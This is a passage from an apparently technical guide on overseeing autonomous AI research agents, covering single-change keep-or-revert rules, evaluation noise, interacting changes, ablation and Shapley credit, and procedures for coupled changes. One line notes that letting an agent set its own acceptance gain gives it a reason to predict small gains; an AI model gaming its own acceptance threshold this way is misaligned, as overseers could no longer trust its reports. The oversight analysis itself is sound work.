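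Before the autoresearch changes, Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with the same command, and noise alone spread the benchmark scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average was 0.2571, just above GPT-2's 0.2565, but three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. A single run could easily have led him to reject a version that was good enough on average. The validation loss, which autoresearch uses, is steadier, and nanochat recommends it for comparing versions trained on the same data.

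Noise can also lead an agent to accept two changes that only help together. In the example with scores of 100, 98, 97 and 106, suppose each run has a random error of 2 points. The agent will wrongly accept A about 24% of the time, then almost certainly accept B and reach 106. But it will also accept many useless and harmful changes because of the same noise, so an overseer would do better to test the pair deliberately.

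Estimating an interaction reliably takes many more runs. For each of the four interactions they report, Wang and colleagues ran four versions of an agent on 97 tasks, eight times each, for a total of 3,104 runs. According to their records, one starting or winning banking agent cost between $535 and $860. If the component versions cost about as much, a single interaction estimate cost at least $2,000. Each estimate was still uncertain by about five points in either direction.

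Stricter acceptance rules can block good changes for the same reason. Wang and colleagues replayed past candidates through a rule that required a higher average score and limited the average loss on individual tasks to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is complete success. The rule used each candidate's scores from two passes over about 20 tasks. It kept the best version in 6 of 16 sets, whereas the methods' own, mostly permissive rules kept it in 15.

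Chance alone could produce many of those rejections. If an agent has an even chance of success on a task, two passes of an identical copy will show an average loss of 0.19 on that task, because the rule counts chance losses but ignores chance gains. An unchanged agent would therefore exceed the limit on average if it had an even chance on slightly more than a quarter of the tasks. Before setting such a limit, an overseer can run the incumbent against itself to measure the loss that appears without any change.

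## How research agents have fared under the rule

The most relevant evidence comes from one long case study and several comparisons of search methods. None tested the same agent on the same problem with and without a single-change rule, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much the rule worsens results.

### One agent over ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin had their agent improve a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, then on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and finally on the much larger ImageNet. Except for the double changes described earlier, each experiment tested one change.

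| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10, next 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, next 29 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, last 21, with new tools and instructions | 8 of 21 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 31 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 2 of 17 | 0.13 |

The first change, the feedforward layer mentioned earlier, produced 79.5% of the total gain on CIFAR-10. After 13 experiments, improvements became rare and small.

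Later results suggest that the agent was not stuck at a local optimum, though it looked that way. Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to published papers, authorised it to edit code and asked it to look for new mechanisms. The share of experiments that changed code, rather than only settings, rose from 5% to 76%. The agent kept 8 of its next 21 changes, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The single-change rule stayed in force throughout, so helpful single changes must have existed during the plateau, but the agent hadn't been trying them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the three interventions helped, because they made them all at once.

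Chance may also have contributed to the plateau. Five of the six changes the agent kept during those 29 experiments gained 0.13 points or less. One gained 0.01 points, equal to one image in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. Seven of the 23 rejected changes lost no more than 0.12 points. The researchers did not repeat every successful experiment, so chance could easily have changed some of these decisions.

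Several settings had opposite effects on the two smaller problems. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose when the agent switched off the image-blending methods Mixup and CutMix. It also rose by 0.46 points when the agent removed drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the model during training. On CIFAR-100, with a model about four times as large, adding mild Mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points and removing drop-path lowered it by 0.60. Label smoothing, which makes the training targets less absolute, was slightly harmful on CIFAR-10 but helpful on CIFAR-100.

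These are sign-changing interactions between a setting and the scale of the problem, although the training procedure also differed somewhat between the two phases. The agent lost several experiments to them because it carried its old settings over to the new problem without checking them. But it didn't need a coupled change to recover, since it could retest each setting separately. An overseer can deal with reversals like these by having the agent retest its most important findings whenever the data or model size changes.

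Safdar and Saadeldin criticise their own workflow for ruling out combinations of two failed ideas. They did not test any such pairs, so nobody knows whether the agent missed a useful one. The 27 changes the agent rejected in its first 42 experiments form 351 pairs, though some combine changes that contradict each other. At the study's median of two and a half hours per run, testing every pair once would have taken about five weeks.

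They attribute most of the agent's preference for small steps to the workflow and the rest to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to minor variations for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. This division is their judgement, because they had only one run of one agent and no run under a looser rule to compare it with.

### Greedy loops and broader searches

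In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They ran six research agents three times each on 18 machine-learning tasks, 324 runs in all. Every run allowed 100 experiments and used the same language model and code editor, so the agents differed mainly in how they chose what to try next.

One of the six agents was autoresearch, reduced to its greedy keep-or-revert loop. The other five kept several versions at once or tried separate chains of ideas. Zou and colleagues then built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts as a greedy loop and branches out if it stalls.

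The scores below are gains on test data that the agents never saw. For most tasks, a score of 1 would mean a gain equal to the full range between the worst and best possible results. The last two columns split the tasks into halves that the researchers call dense and sparse in opportunities for improvement.

| Agent | Method | All tasks | Dense half | Sparse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then branches | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
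| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy loop | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | Tree search | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The simplest agent, a greedy loop, did as well overall as the best tree search, AI Scientist v2. Results varied a lot between runs. On one task, in which a model learns to recognise digits a few classes at a time, the greedy loop averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.230, and AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339. Across all tasks, the variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.010 for the greedy loop's average and 0.013 for AI Scientist v2's, so the 0.001 difference between them is too small to be meaningful.

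Zou and colleagues argue that a greedy loop does well where small edits often help, but stalls where most edits fail and progress needs a different approach. The greedy loop did come first on the dense half of the tasks and sixth of seven on the sparse half. But the researchers sorted the tasks afterwards, using the agents' own results. Their measure also ignores every version that failed to beat the starting program, so it reflects the size of the gains for a given amount of code change rather than how often edits helped.

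Two of the nine sparse tasks account for almost all of the gap between the greedy loop and AI Scientist v2. On the other seven, the two agents average 0.035 and 0.036. One of the two tasks involves recognising coloured digits, where AI Scientist v2's results varied so much that its lead could be luck. The other involves learning from unlabelled images. The greedy loop scored only 0.003 on that task, with hardly any variation between runs, while each of the other five original agents scored at least 0.066. This is good evidence, though from a single task, that a greedy loop can get stuck where other methods do not.

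AdaptiveSearch switches methods once its total gain over the last 50 experiments is 0.025 or less. It then takes up to three of the best versions so far and develops each on a separate branch. The first idea on each branch must use a different mechanism from those on the other branches.

AdaptiveSearch's lead of 0.015 over AI Scientist v2 is about one standard error if its runs vary as much as the others did, so it could be chance. AdaptiveSearch also had an advantage unrelated to branching. After the switch, it steered its search using a measure of how far the code had moved that the researchers had calibrated on the earlier 324 runs. They did not test the switch, the branches and the steering separately. Branching after a stall is reasonable to try, but this study doesn't establish how much it helps.

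The study compares keeping one incumbent with keeping several, so its results don't test the single-change rule. The greedy loop limited which versions the agent could keep, but not how many edits it could make at once. The shared editor could rewrite an entire file of up to 500 lines in one step. An agent limited to one idea per candidate might have done better or worse than the greedy loop.

### Moving several settings together

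Ferreira and colleagues compared language-model agents with older optimization algorithms on the autoresearch task. One of these algorithms, CMA-ES, can learn that two settings should move together. It draws each trial's settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it describes with three things:

- The mean is its current best guess for every setting.
- The step size controls how far trials typically fall from that guess.
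- The covariance matrix contains a number for each pair of settings. A positive number makes the two tend to rise or fall together, and a negative number makes one tend to rise as the other falls.

CMA-ES updates all three as results arrive. If the best trials so far combine a large batch with a high learning rate, the number for that pair becomes positive, and later trials mostly raise both or lower both. In the earlier example with these two settings, CMA-ES could learn to double both together. It only handles numerical settings that someone has listed in advance, so it can't write a new component or discover that two pieces of code belong together.

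Each method in the comparison had 24 hours of training time for each of three random seeds. Lower scores are better, and every method started from about 0.991.

| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
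| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing settings only | 0.9904 | 1% |

The older algorithms clearly beat the agent that could only choose settings. An agent that could edit code came much closer, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it did about as well as TPE, the best of the older algorithms. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the ranking may no longer hold.

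Ferreira and colleagues emphasise that CMA-ES and TPE kept track of earlier results and learned to avoid settings that exhaust the memory. They do not attribute CMA-ES's success to moving settings together. Memory use does depend on several settings jointly, so the covariance matrix may have helped CMA-ES avoid running out. But TPE, which in its usual form models each setting separately, did at least as well.

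The worst agent in the table could change all 14 settings in every trial, but its average distance between one trial and the next was a tenth of CMA-ES's, and it finished almost where it began. An overseer who lifts a single-change rule may therefore see little difference, because an agent that is allowed to make coupled changes still has to find which ones work together.

Centaur gives the language model some of that information. On 30% of trials, the model sees CMA-ES's proposal, mean, step size and covariance matrix, and can propose something else. With Claude Opus 4.6, this produced the best average in the study. Performance fell sharply when the model made 80% of the proposals. The researchers did not test whether the model used the covariance matrix.

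### Combining earlier ideas

Evolutionary coding agents keep a population of programs and ask a language model to modify or combine them. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four such systems on mathematical and programming problems. They used a language model to label every edit with one or more of nine types, such as tuning, bug fixes and composition (putting components together).

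About two-thirds of the edits had at least two labels, and composition plus tuning was one of the most common combinations. A strict single-change rule would have forbidden many of these edits, though they were not necessarily better for being combined. The three types of edit most likely to raise the score were bringing in an external software library, making the program more efficient and changing its architecture, and composition was not among them.

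Each run had 100 iterations, but the best program was usually only a few edits from the starting one, with a median of six for the mathematical problems and four for the programming ones. Most of the other edits were on branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical constants with an ordinary optimizer, using 24 tests per program. Tuning matched or beat the full run's best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the two. Late progress on these mathematical problems therefore rarely depended on new combinations of ideas. But the optimizer could adjust several constants at once, typically six, so the result doesn't show that tuning them one at a time would have worked as well.

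About 30% of the lines of code the agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, often only five iterations before. The researchers regard this as wasted effort, and much of it probably is, but some may be useful because an agent also restores deleted lines when it retries a rejected idea on a better program.

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, report more direct evidence about combining programs. Their agent can rewrite its own search method during a run, and it introduced some form of recombination on 14 of 21 tasks. On one programming task, candidates that combined earlier programs improved on their parents by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.5 for other kinds of edit. In response, the agent raised the share of attempts that combined programs from one-third to two-thirds.

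The final benefit on that task was small. Organon scored 2,262.7 and the next best system scored 2,254.3, which was Organon's narrowest lead on any of the ten programming tasks. A combination can also beat its parents just by joining improvements that already worked separately.

Organon's best-documented escape from a plateau came without recombination. While trying to pack 26 circles into a square, the agent made no progress for 17 attempts. It found that the results of its best programs depended on how long they ran, so rerunning the same code did not reproduce the best arrangement. The agent began saving the arrangement itself as a list of numbers, and the score rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

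Other episodes show why it can help to keep versions that are not currently the best. On one task, large redesigns succeeded only when they started from short programs, but the agent had been discarding those programs because longer ones scored higher. On another, the winning program descended from one that the agent had discarded by mistake and later restored. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on training a small language model, found that the best runs preserved weak signals long enough to check them. An agent under a single-change rule can do the same if it saves its rejected versions as well as their scores.

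Ahmed and colleagues leave repeated runs and ablations to future work. Their study shows what the agent did before its scores improved, but not how much each change to its search method contributed.

### Signs that the rule is the problem

When an agent stops improving, the overseer should first check whether the test still works. Organon's logs contain several false plateaus. On one task, seven of the first eight candidates failed because of a rule about indenting an import statement. On another, timing noise of about 5% hid which programs were faster until the agent began ranking them by repeated measurements. On a third, all four systems in the comparison reached exactly the same score, which suggests little was left to gain.

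A long run of rejections is weak evidence that single changes have stopped working. On CIFAR-10, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent once had 13 rejections in a row before a single change succeeded. During its plateau, the agent succeeded 21% of the time, and at that rate ten attempts in a row will all fail about 10% of the time. At the ImageNet success rate of 12%, that rises to 29%.

If an agent's proposals have become repetitive, it is probably short of ideas. After its last success on ImageNet, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried five variations on the component it had just accepted, and all five failed. It repeatedly wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation. If new tools, papers or instructions lead to more successful single changes, as they did on CIFAR-10, the rule was not what had stopped the agent.

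Several other signs point to the rule:

- **The agent names a missing partner.** Before an experiment, it predicts that a change will fail unless something specific changes too, and the result fits the prediction.
- **Plausible changes fail badly.** A new component makes the program crash, run out of memory or lose far more than expected, and a second edit might fix the problem. One new attention design cost Safdar and Saadeldin's agent 14.7 points on ImageNet, and no later entry in their published record mentions retuning it.
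- **The agent keeps bundling.** It repeatedly asks for exceptions, or describes two changes as one.
- **Old failures start to succeed.** A change that the agent once rejected helps after it has accepted another. Retesting rejected ideas one at a time may be enough to deal with this.

The only direct proof that the rule is holding an agent back is a pair of changes that each lower the score alone but raise it together, in repeated runs against the same incumbent. An overseer can look for such a pair by reserving a fixed number of experiments. Half test pairs of rejected changes that the agent has a reason to combine, and half test new single changes unrelated to its recent work. If only the pairs succeed, the rule is probably holding the agent back. If only the new single changes succeed, the agent needed better ideas. If neither succeeds, the overseer has learned little, because the agent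 may have chosen the wrong pairs.

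## Crediting the parts of a combined change

When several changes go in together and the score improves, an overseer may want to know what each one contributed. A part that uses a lot of memory or makes the code harder to read may be worth dropping if it adds little. The usual way to find out is an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the difference. The result depends on which other parts are present.

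### Removing parts and adding them

A removal ablation starts from the full system and takes out one part at a time, putting each back before removing the next. This measures what each part contributes alongside the others. An addition ablation starts from the baseline and adds the parts, either one on top of another or each on its own. Adding a part on its own measures what it contributes without the others. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) used both methods to study six kinds of background information that help a language model propose theorems. For each of 61 theorems, the model ran once with all six kinds, six times with one missing, and six times with only one.

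These amounts can differ a lot. The table shows two redundant parts, which do much the same job, and the earlier pair of parts that need each other.

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Total gain | Credit by addition | Credit by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 70 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 11 | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 1 |
| Need each other | 100 | 98 | 97 | 106 | 6 | A −2, B −3 | A 9, B 8 |

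When two parts are redundant, removing either one makes it look nearly useless, because the other still provides most of the same benefit. Adding each part alone credits the two with a total of 20 points, though their combined gain is only 11. When the parts need each other, adding either one alone makes it look harmful, while removing each in turn credits the two with a total of 17 points for a combined gain of 6.

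For two parts, a part's credit by removal equals its credit by addition plus the interaction, which is −9 in the first row and +11 in the second. If the two credits are equal, the parts do not interact. With three or more parts, the two credits can be equal even though the parts interact in combinations that neither method tested.

In real systems, removing a part can badly understate its contribution when other parts can replace it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where the task is to identify which of two people receives something. Three components contribute most to this task, and eight others can take over if those three are missing. The model's preference for the right name started at 2.57, and removing the main three components lowered it by only 0.28. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 total from removing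 each one separately.

However, small losses from removal do not prove that parts are redundant. *NoeVera* (2026) presents a research system that searches its stored knowledge in several ways. Removing any single component lowered the overall score of 0.80 by at most 0.03, while replacing the whole arrangement lowered it by 0.10 to 0.12. The paper concludes that the components must be acting together, but the losses from removing each of four search components separately (0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03) add up to 0.10, so the components may instead make small, independent contributions.

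Adding parts one at a time always accounts for the whole gain, but each part's share depends on the order. In the redundant example, adding A first gives A 10 points and B 1, and adding B first reverses the shares. When the parts help only in combination, adding A first gives A −2 and B +8, while adding B first gives B −3 and A +9. The gains in a keep-or-revert log depend on the order in the same way.

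### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, removes this dependence on order. It gives each part its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. For two parts, there are only two orders:

credit for A = ½ × (A only − neither) + ½ × (both − B only)

In the redundant example, A and B each get ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. When the parts need each other, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. The credits add up to the total gain in both cases: 11 in the first and 6 in the second.

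For two parts, the Shapley value is the same as the main effect. With more parts they can differ, because the main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other parts, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every combination, which means 32 scores for five parts and 1,024 for ten.

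*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies the Shapley value to AI agents by testing every combination of alternative versions of an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. It reports that combining modules with high Shapley values consistently improves results.

A fair division of credit does not tell an overseer which part is safe to remove, though. Each part in these three systems has the same Shapley value:

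| Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley credit for each part | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 5.5 | 1 | 11 |
| 70 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 81 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 5.5 | 11 | 11 |

Suppose the overseer finds a security flaw in A. Removing A loses almost nothing in the first system and the entire gain in the third. In the 106-point example, A's credit of 3.5 is less than half of the loss from removing it.

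As with any revert, the overseer has to test the system without the part before deciding whether to remove it, and test again before removing anything else. In the first system, removing either part alone lowers the score by 1 point, but then removing the other lowers it by another 10.

### A factorial ablation of a simulator agent

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Their main test used GEOS, which models underground rock and fluids.

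- R (retrieval) lets the agent search the simulator's documentation by meaning.
- S (stop check) prevents the agent from finishing until its files pass a format check, up to a limited number of retries.
- X (validator) offers the same format check as a tool that the agent can use while it works.
- M (memory) puts a short cheat sheet in the agent's instructions.

The four aids have 16 combinations, and the researchers ran the eight that contain an even number of aids. They also ran S, X and M together. They later repeated the experiment with OpenFOAM, which simulates fluid flow. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the agent's files match correct ones. Each GEOS figure is the average of three runs, while each OpenFOAM figure comes from one run.

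| Aids | GEOS, 17 tasks | GEOS, 10 harder tasks | OpenFOAM, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| R, M | 0.885 | | 0.689 |
| S, M | 0.919 | | 0.835 |
| R, S | 0.857 | | 0.870 |
| X, M | 0.921 | 0.768 | 0.697 |
| R, X | 0.893 | | 0.685 |
| S, X | 0.917 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 | | 0.854 |
| S, X, M (extra) | 0.911 | 0.783 | 0.847 |

Each aid appears in four of the eight planned combinations. On the 17 GEOS tasks, the main effects were −0.037 for R, −0.008 for S, +0.011 for X and +0.008 for M. The variation between runs implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the harm from retrieval (R) is clearly larger than the noise.

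This is a resolution IV design, so it can't separate every interaction between two aids. The number of aids is always even, so whenever R and S are both present or both absent, X and M are also either both present or both absent. The experiment therefore gives only one combined figure for the R–S and X–M interactions. It also combines R–X with S–M, and R–M with S–X. On the 17 GEOS tasks, the three combined interactions are −0.021, +0.014 and +0.004, with a standard error of about 0.018. None is clearly different from zero, but opposite interactions within a pair could have cancelled out.

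Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design partly because two aids, such as R and S, might help only when combined. But their eight combinations could not have distinguished an interaction between R and S from one between X and M. They also ran one extra combination. If they had added two more, S alone and X alone, they could have separated all six pairwise interactions, assuming that no three aids interact.

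Those two missing runs would also have shown whether S and X are redundant, which is plausible because they use the same check. On the ten harder tasks, the researchers ran only three of the eight planned combinations, and every version with aids included X. Adding S to X and M raised the score from 0.768 to 0.783, a difference that could easily be chance. These results do not establish Ho and colleagues' claim that S is the dominant aid on GEOS. Most of the improvement came from two tasks on which the unaided agent did badly, and on both tasks the agent did as well with X and M as with S and X.

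The OpenFOAM results are much clearer. The four planned combinations with S scored between 0.835 and 0.870, and the four without it scored between 0.681 and 0.697. S added about 0.17 whatever else was present, so removal, addition and the Shapley value would all give it similar credit. X, which offers the agent the same check that S enforces but leaves it optional, made almost no difference.

Ho and colleagues attribute this gain to S stopping the agent from leaving out required files. But even the unaided agent produced every required file on all 30 tasks, so the gain must have come from what the files contained. The experiment shows that S helped but doesn't establish why.

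They also tested the aids on LAMMPS, a molecular simulator, but in only six combinations for each model. With DeepSeek's model, they report that M had the largest effect, 2.13 points on a ten-point scale. But every combination except the unaided agent included M, so that figure includes whatever the other aids added. They report an effect of +0.91 for S, yet in the only two combinations that differ by S alone, adding it lowered the score from 6.89 to 6.67. An overseer should check that the combinations are balanced before relying on an average effect.

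### When more combinations change the answer

Testing more combinations can reverse the conclusion of a simple ablation. *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four optional parts of an optimization algorithm, using 29 test problems and 13,920 runs. One part, called drift, was clearly harmful. Another, which refines the best solutions found so far, seemed helpful on average, but its benefit disappeared when drift was switched off. The refinement was probably repairing damage that drift had caused. A removal ablation of the full algorithm would have tested the refinement only with drift switched on, and so would have overstated its value.

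*RecRSI* (2026) reports the opposite result for an agent that designs recommendation algorithms. Explicitly limiting the kinds of design the agent could try improved its results only when it also received feedback linking earlier results to specific design choices. The limits gave no advantage when the agent received a general summary of past experiments instead. The interaction between the limits and the feedback was 0.61 percentage points, compared with a total gain of 5.68% for the full system.

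A part may also do two things at once. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translates queries from business terms into database code, and the translated code is also the only place where the agent sees the database's real table and column names. On one set of 197 tasks, the agent succeeded 64.8% of the time with the translator and 58.2% without it. The 6.6-point difference could have been due to chance, so the translator seemed to matter little.

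The researchers then replaced the translator with a simple lookup tool that supplied the names but translated nothing, and success rose to 83.1%. Seeing the names raised success by 24.9 points, while having to work through the translator lowered it by 18.3. In another test, they replaced the names in the databases with meaningless codes that the agent couldn't guess. Removing the translator now lowered success by 56.8 points, but the lookup tool still did 8.4 points better than the translator. When removing a part causes a large loss, an overseer can try a simpler replacement before concluding that the part is necessary.

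Chance can create interactions that look just as striking. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five agent components (planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on 100 questions, using a small model from 2024. Liu then repeated some of the combinations, for a total of ten runs each. These are the scores for the full agent, and for versions without memory, reflection or both:

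| Version | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| All five components | 0.210 | 0.177 |
| Without memory | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| Without reflection | 0.210 | 0.181 |
| Without either | 0.147 | 0.181 |

In the first run, the agent scored higher without memory and no worse without reflection, but removing both lowered its score by 0.063. Someone relying on a removal ablation would have dropped both components. Over ten runs, however, the four versions scored almost the same, and the interaction shrank from −0.107 to +0.007.

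Most of Liu's 32 scores come from a single run, so they are good evidence that tools mattered most but weak evidence about interactions. Memory raised the score by 0.028 when added alone but lowered it by 0.044 when added last. Its Shapley value was −0.016, an average over combinations in which its effect ranged from +0.063 to −0.104. Much of that range may be noise.

Liu also claims that an agent adding one component at a time would get stuck on a set of school mathematics problems. The published scores contradict this, because an agent under a single-change rule could have reached the best result in the experiment by improving at each step. Tools alone scored 0.22, adding reflection raised the score to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning raised it to the best result, 0.43.

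Even ten runs of each version may be too few to detect a small interaction. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), which considers how to pay contributors for successive improvements to a system, estimates that detecting an interaction worth 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs per pair of changes, or about 13 hours of computing. In one test with ten runs per combination, the results did not confirm the clearly positive interaction that the researchers had predicted.

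### Whether agents can plan ablations

An overseer could ask the agent to plan these tests itself. In *ABGEN*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models a research paper's background, method and main results, and asked them to design an ablation for a named part of the method. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for human experts. Its designs were weakest on consistency with the original experiment.

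An automated judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the best model and the human experts almost identical scores, although human raters saw a clear difference between them. An overseer who uses one model to check another's ablation plan could have the same problem.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) set a harder task, because the models also had to choose which parts to test. In one half, they read a paper up to the end of its method section and proposed five ablations, and the researchers compared these with the ablations actually run for the paper. In the other half, they read a full paper and tried to identify the ablations that reviewers had found missing. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the expected ablations on average.

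Ten doctoral students also tried the first task, each on one paper. They scored 0.66 on a measure that rewards finding the paper's ablations without adding irrelevant ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. The models were better at suggesting parts to remove than at proposing sensible replacements, and often suggested adjusting minor settings instead. Giving them tools and several steps to work through the problem did not help. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's agents may well do better.

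Some agents already both plan and run ablations. *AblateCell* (2026) describes one that reproduces the results of published models of living cells, then changes their components and measures the effect. In one model, changing the internal representation that combines the inputs raised the prediction error by up to 30%, while changing a component meant to filter out unwanted information lowered it by up to 3%. These are the largest changes over several trials of each component, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

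Neither benchmark specifically tests whether a model knows when to test parts in combination. A model could score well on both by proposing sensible changes to one component at a time, and still miss that two parts are redundant or work only together. For a coupled change with two parts, an overseer can avoid this by requiring the agent to run all four versions (neither part, each part alone, and both) and repeat each run.

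## Letting an agent propose coupled changes

An overseer can keep the single-change rule for most experiments and still let the agent test changes that may work only together. The table gives one way to do this in six steps. A step marked "inferred" follows from the evidence in earlier sections, but none of the systems described below uses it in that form.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Single changes stay the default. The agent may propose a coupled change after a stall, or within a fixed share of its experiments. | Existing systems broaden their search after a stall or schedule combinations regularly. The cap on coupled changes is inferred. |
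| 2. The agent lists the parts, explains why each needs the others, and predicts what each will do alone. | Existing systems record predictions for each edit. Predictions about missing partners are inferred. |
| 3. The agent builds each part so that it can be switched on and off separately. | In use |
| 4. The agent runs the combinations. | In use for two parts |
| 5. The agent drops parts that prove unnecessary. | Some systems may keep one part instead of the combination. A systematic check is inferred. |
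| 6. The agent merges the rest as one unit and records which part depends on which. | Inferred |

### When to allow a coupled change

A fixed share of experiments is the easiest limit to enforce. With 200 experiments and a share of 10%, the agent has 20 runs for coupled changes. That is enough for one careful test of a pair (four versions, four runs each) and one run for each of four other pairs. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest a similar policy, in which most experiments build on the incumbent and a minority try a neglected direction, return to an earlier version or combine two failed ideas. They also suggest requiring a new mechanism at regular intervals, however likely the agent thinks it is to work. They have not tested either suggestion.

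A simple schedule may be good enough for deciding when an agent should try combined changes. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves commercial recommendation models by rotating between several kinds of experiment, one of which combines changes from earlier experiments. The researchers replayed 473 past experiments under different schedules, and the more complex schedules did not consistently beat a fixed rotation.

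The other option is to wait until progress stalls. In *AutoScientists* (2026), where teams of agents work in parallel, a team may reorganise after, for example, ten experiments without an improvement. The wait should be long enough that bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the stall. At the 21% success rate mentioned earlier, the chance that 13 attempts in a row all fail is below 5%. At 12%, it takes 24 attempts for the chance to fall below 5%.

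After a stall, the overseer should permit coupled changes but not demand them. In a programming task reported by Ahmed and colleagues, the agent noticed that its main families of ideas were running out and ordered a structural change to the leading program. This led to large edits that lost points, and the last 23 attempts set no new record. The agent blamed this instruction. Earlier in the run, none of the first five candidates had beaten the starting score. The agent then limited the size of edits, and two of the next six candidates set records. Coupled changes can be small, so this episode isn't direct evidence against them, but it does suggest starting with changes that have two or three small parts.

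### What the agent declares first

In a useful declaration for the pair that scores 98 and 97 alone and 106 together, the agent would explain why A fails without B and why B fails without A, and predict roughly what A alone, B alone, and the two together will score. This makes the agent's claim testable, because if A alone beats the incumbent, A didn't need B.

Some systems already require an agent to predict the effects of its edits. One is AHE, a harness-revision method discussed earlier, which Lin, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). For each edit, the agent records the failure it saw, the suspected cause, the fix, and the tasks it expects the edit to fix or thinks it might break. After the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a similar record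 that separates the losses the agent predicted from those it did not.

AHE can test several edits in one evaluation because the agent predicts which tasks each edit will affect. If one edit should fix task 12 and another should fix task 40, the results on those two tasks provide evidence about each edit. This doesn't work when both edits should fix the same tasks, as the parts of a coupled change usually will. Lin and colleagues also found that their agent reliably predicted what its edits would fix, but not what they would break. Stating predictions in advance therefore can't replace running the parts separately, though it does stop the agent from making up a reason afterwards.

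Wang and colleagues accept coupled changes if the agent states the dependencies and the reasons for them. In AGE, a method they built after their study of evolved agents, the agent must state the behaviour it observed, the mechanism it suspects, when the new behaviour should apply and what drawbacks it might have. It may then edit several interdependent files together. AGE scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than the best of four existing methods in each of four settings. But the researchers introduced this requirement along with three other revisions, so the gain may not come from it.

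If A has already failed alone, its score is known, so the agent can predict a symptom instead. Suppose it thinks A fails because training becomes unstable. The training error should then jump around when A runs alone and settle down when B is added.

The overseer should set the minimum gain for accepting a coupled change. In *Pro² Agent*, a change passes if it achieves the gain the agent itself predicted, which gives the agent a reason to predict a small gain.

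### Switching each part on and off

The agent can commit each part separately on a branch from the incumbent, then build each version by applying the commits that version needs. This leaves no extra code behind, but it works smoothly only if the parts edit different lines. Lin and colleagues make that more likely by keeping seven kinds of component, such as prompts, tools and long-term memory, in separate files, so that adding one kind doesn't require editing another. They also give each logical edit its own commit.

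A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off. If each part of a coupled change has its own flag, a single copy of the program can run every combination of parts, even if they edit the same function. One of the evolved coding agents that Wang and colleagues studied has four such flags. Each turns on a different check before the agent submits its work, such as whether the agent has looked at the tests.

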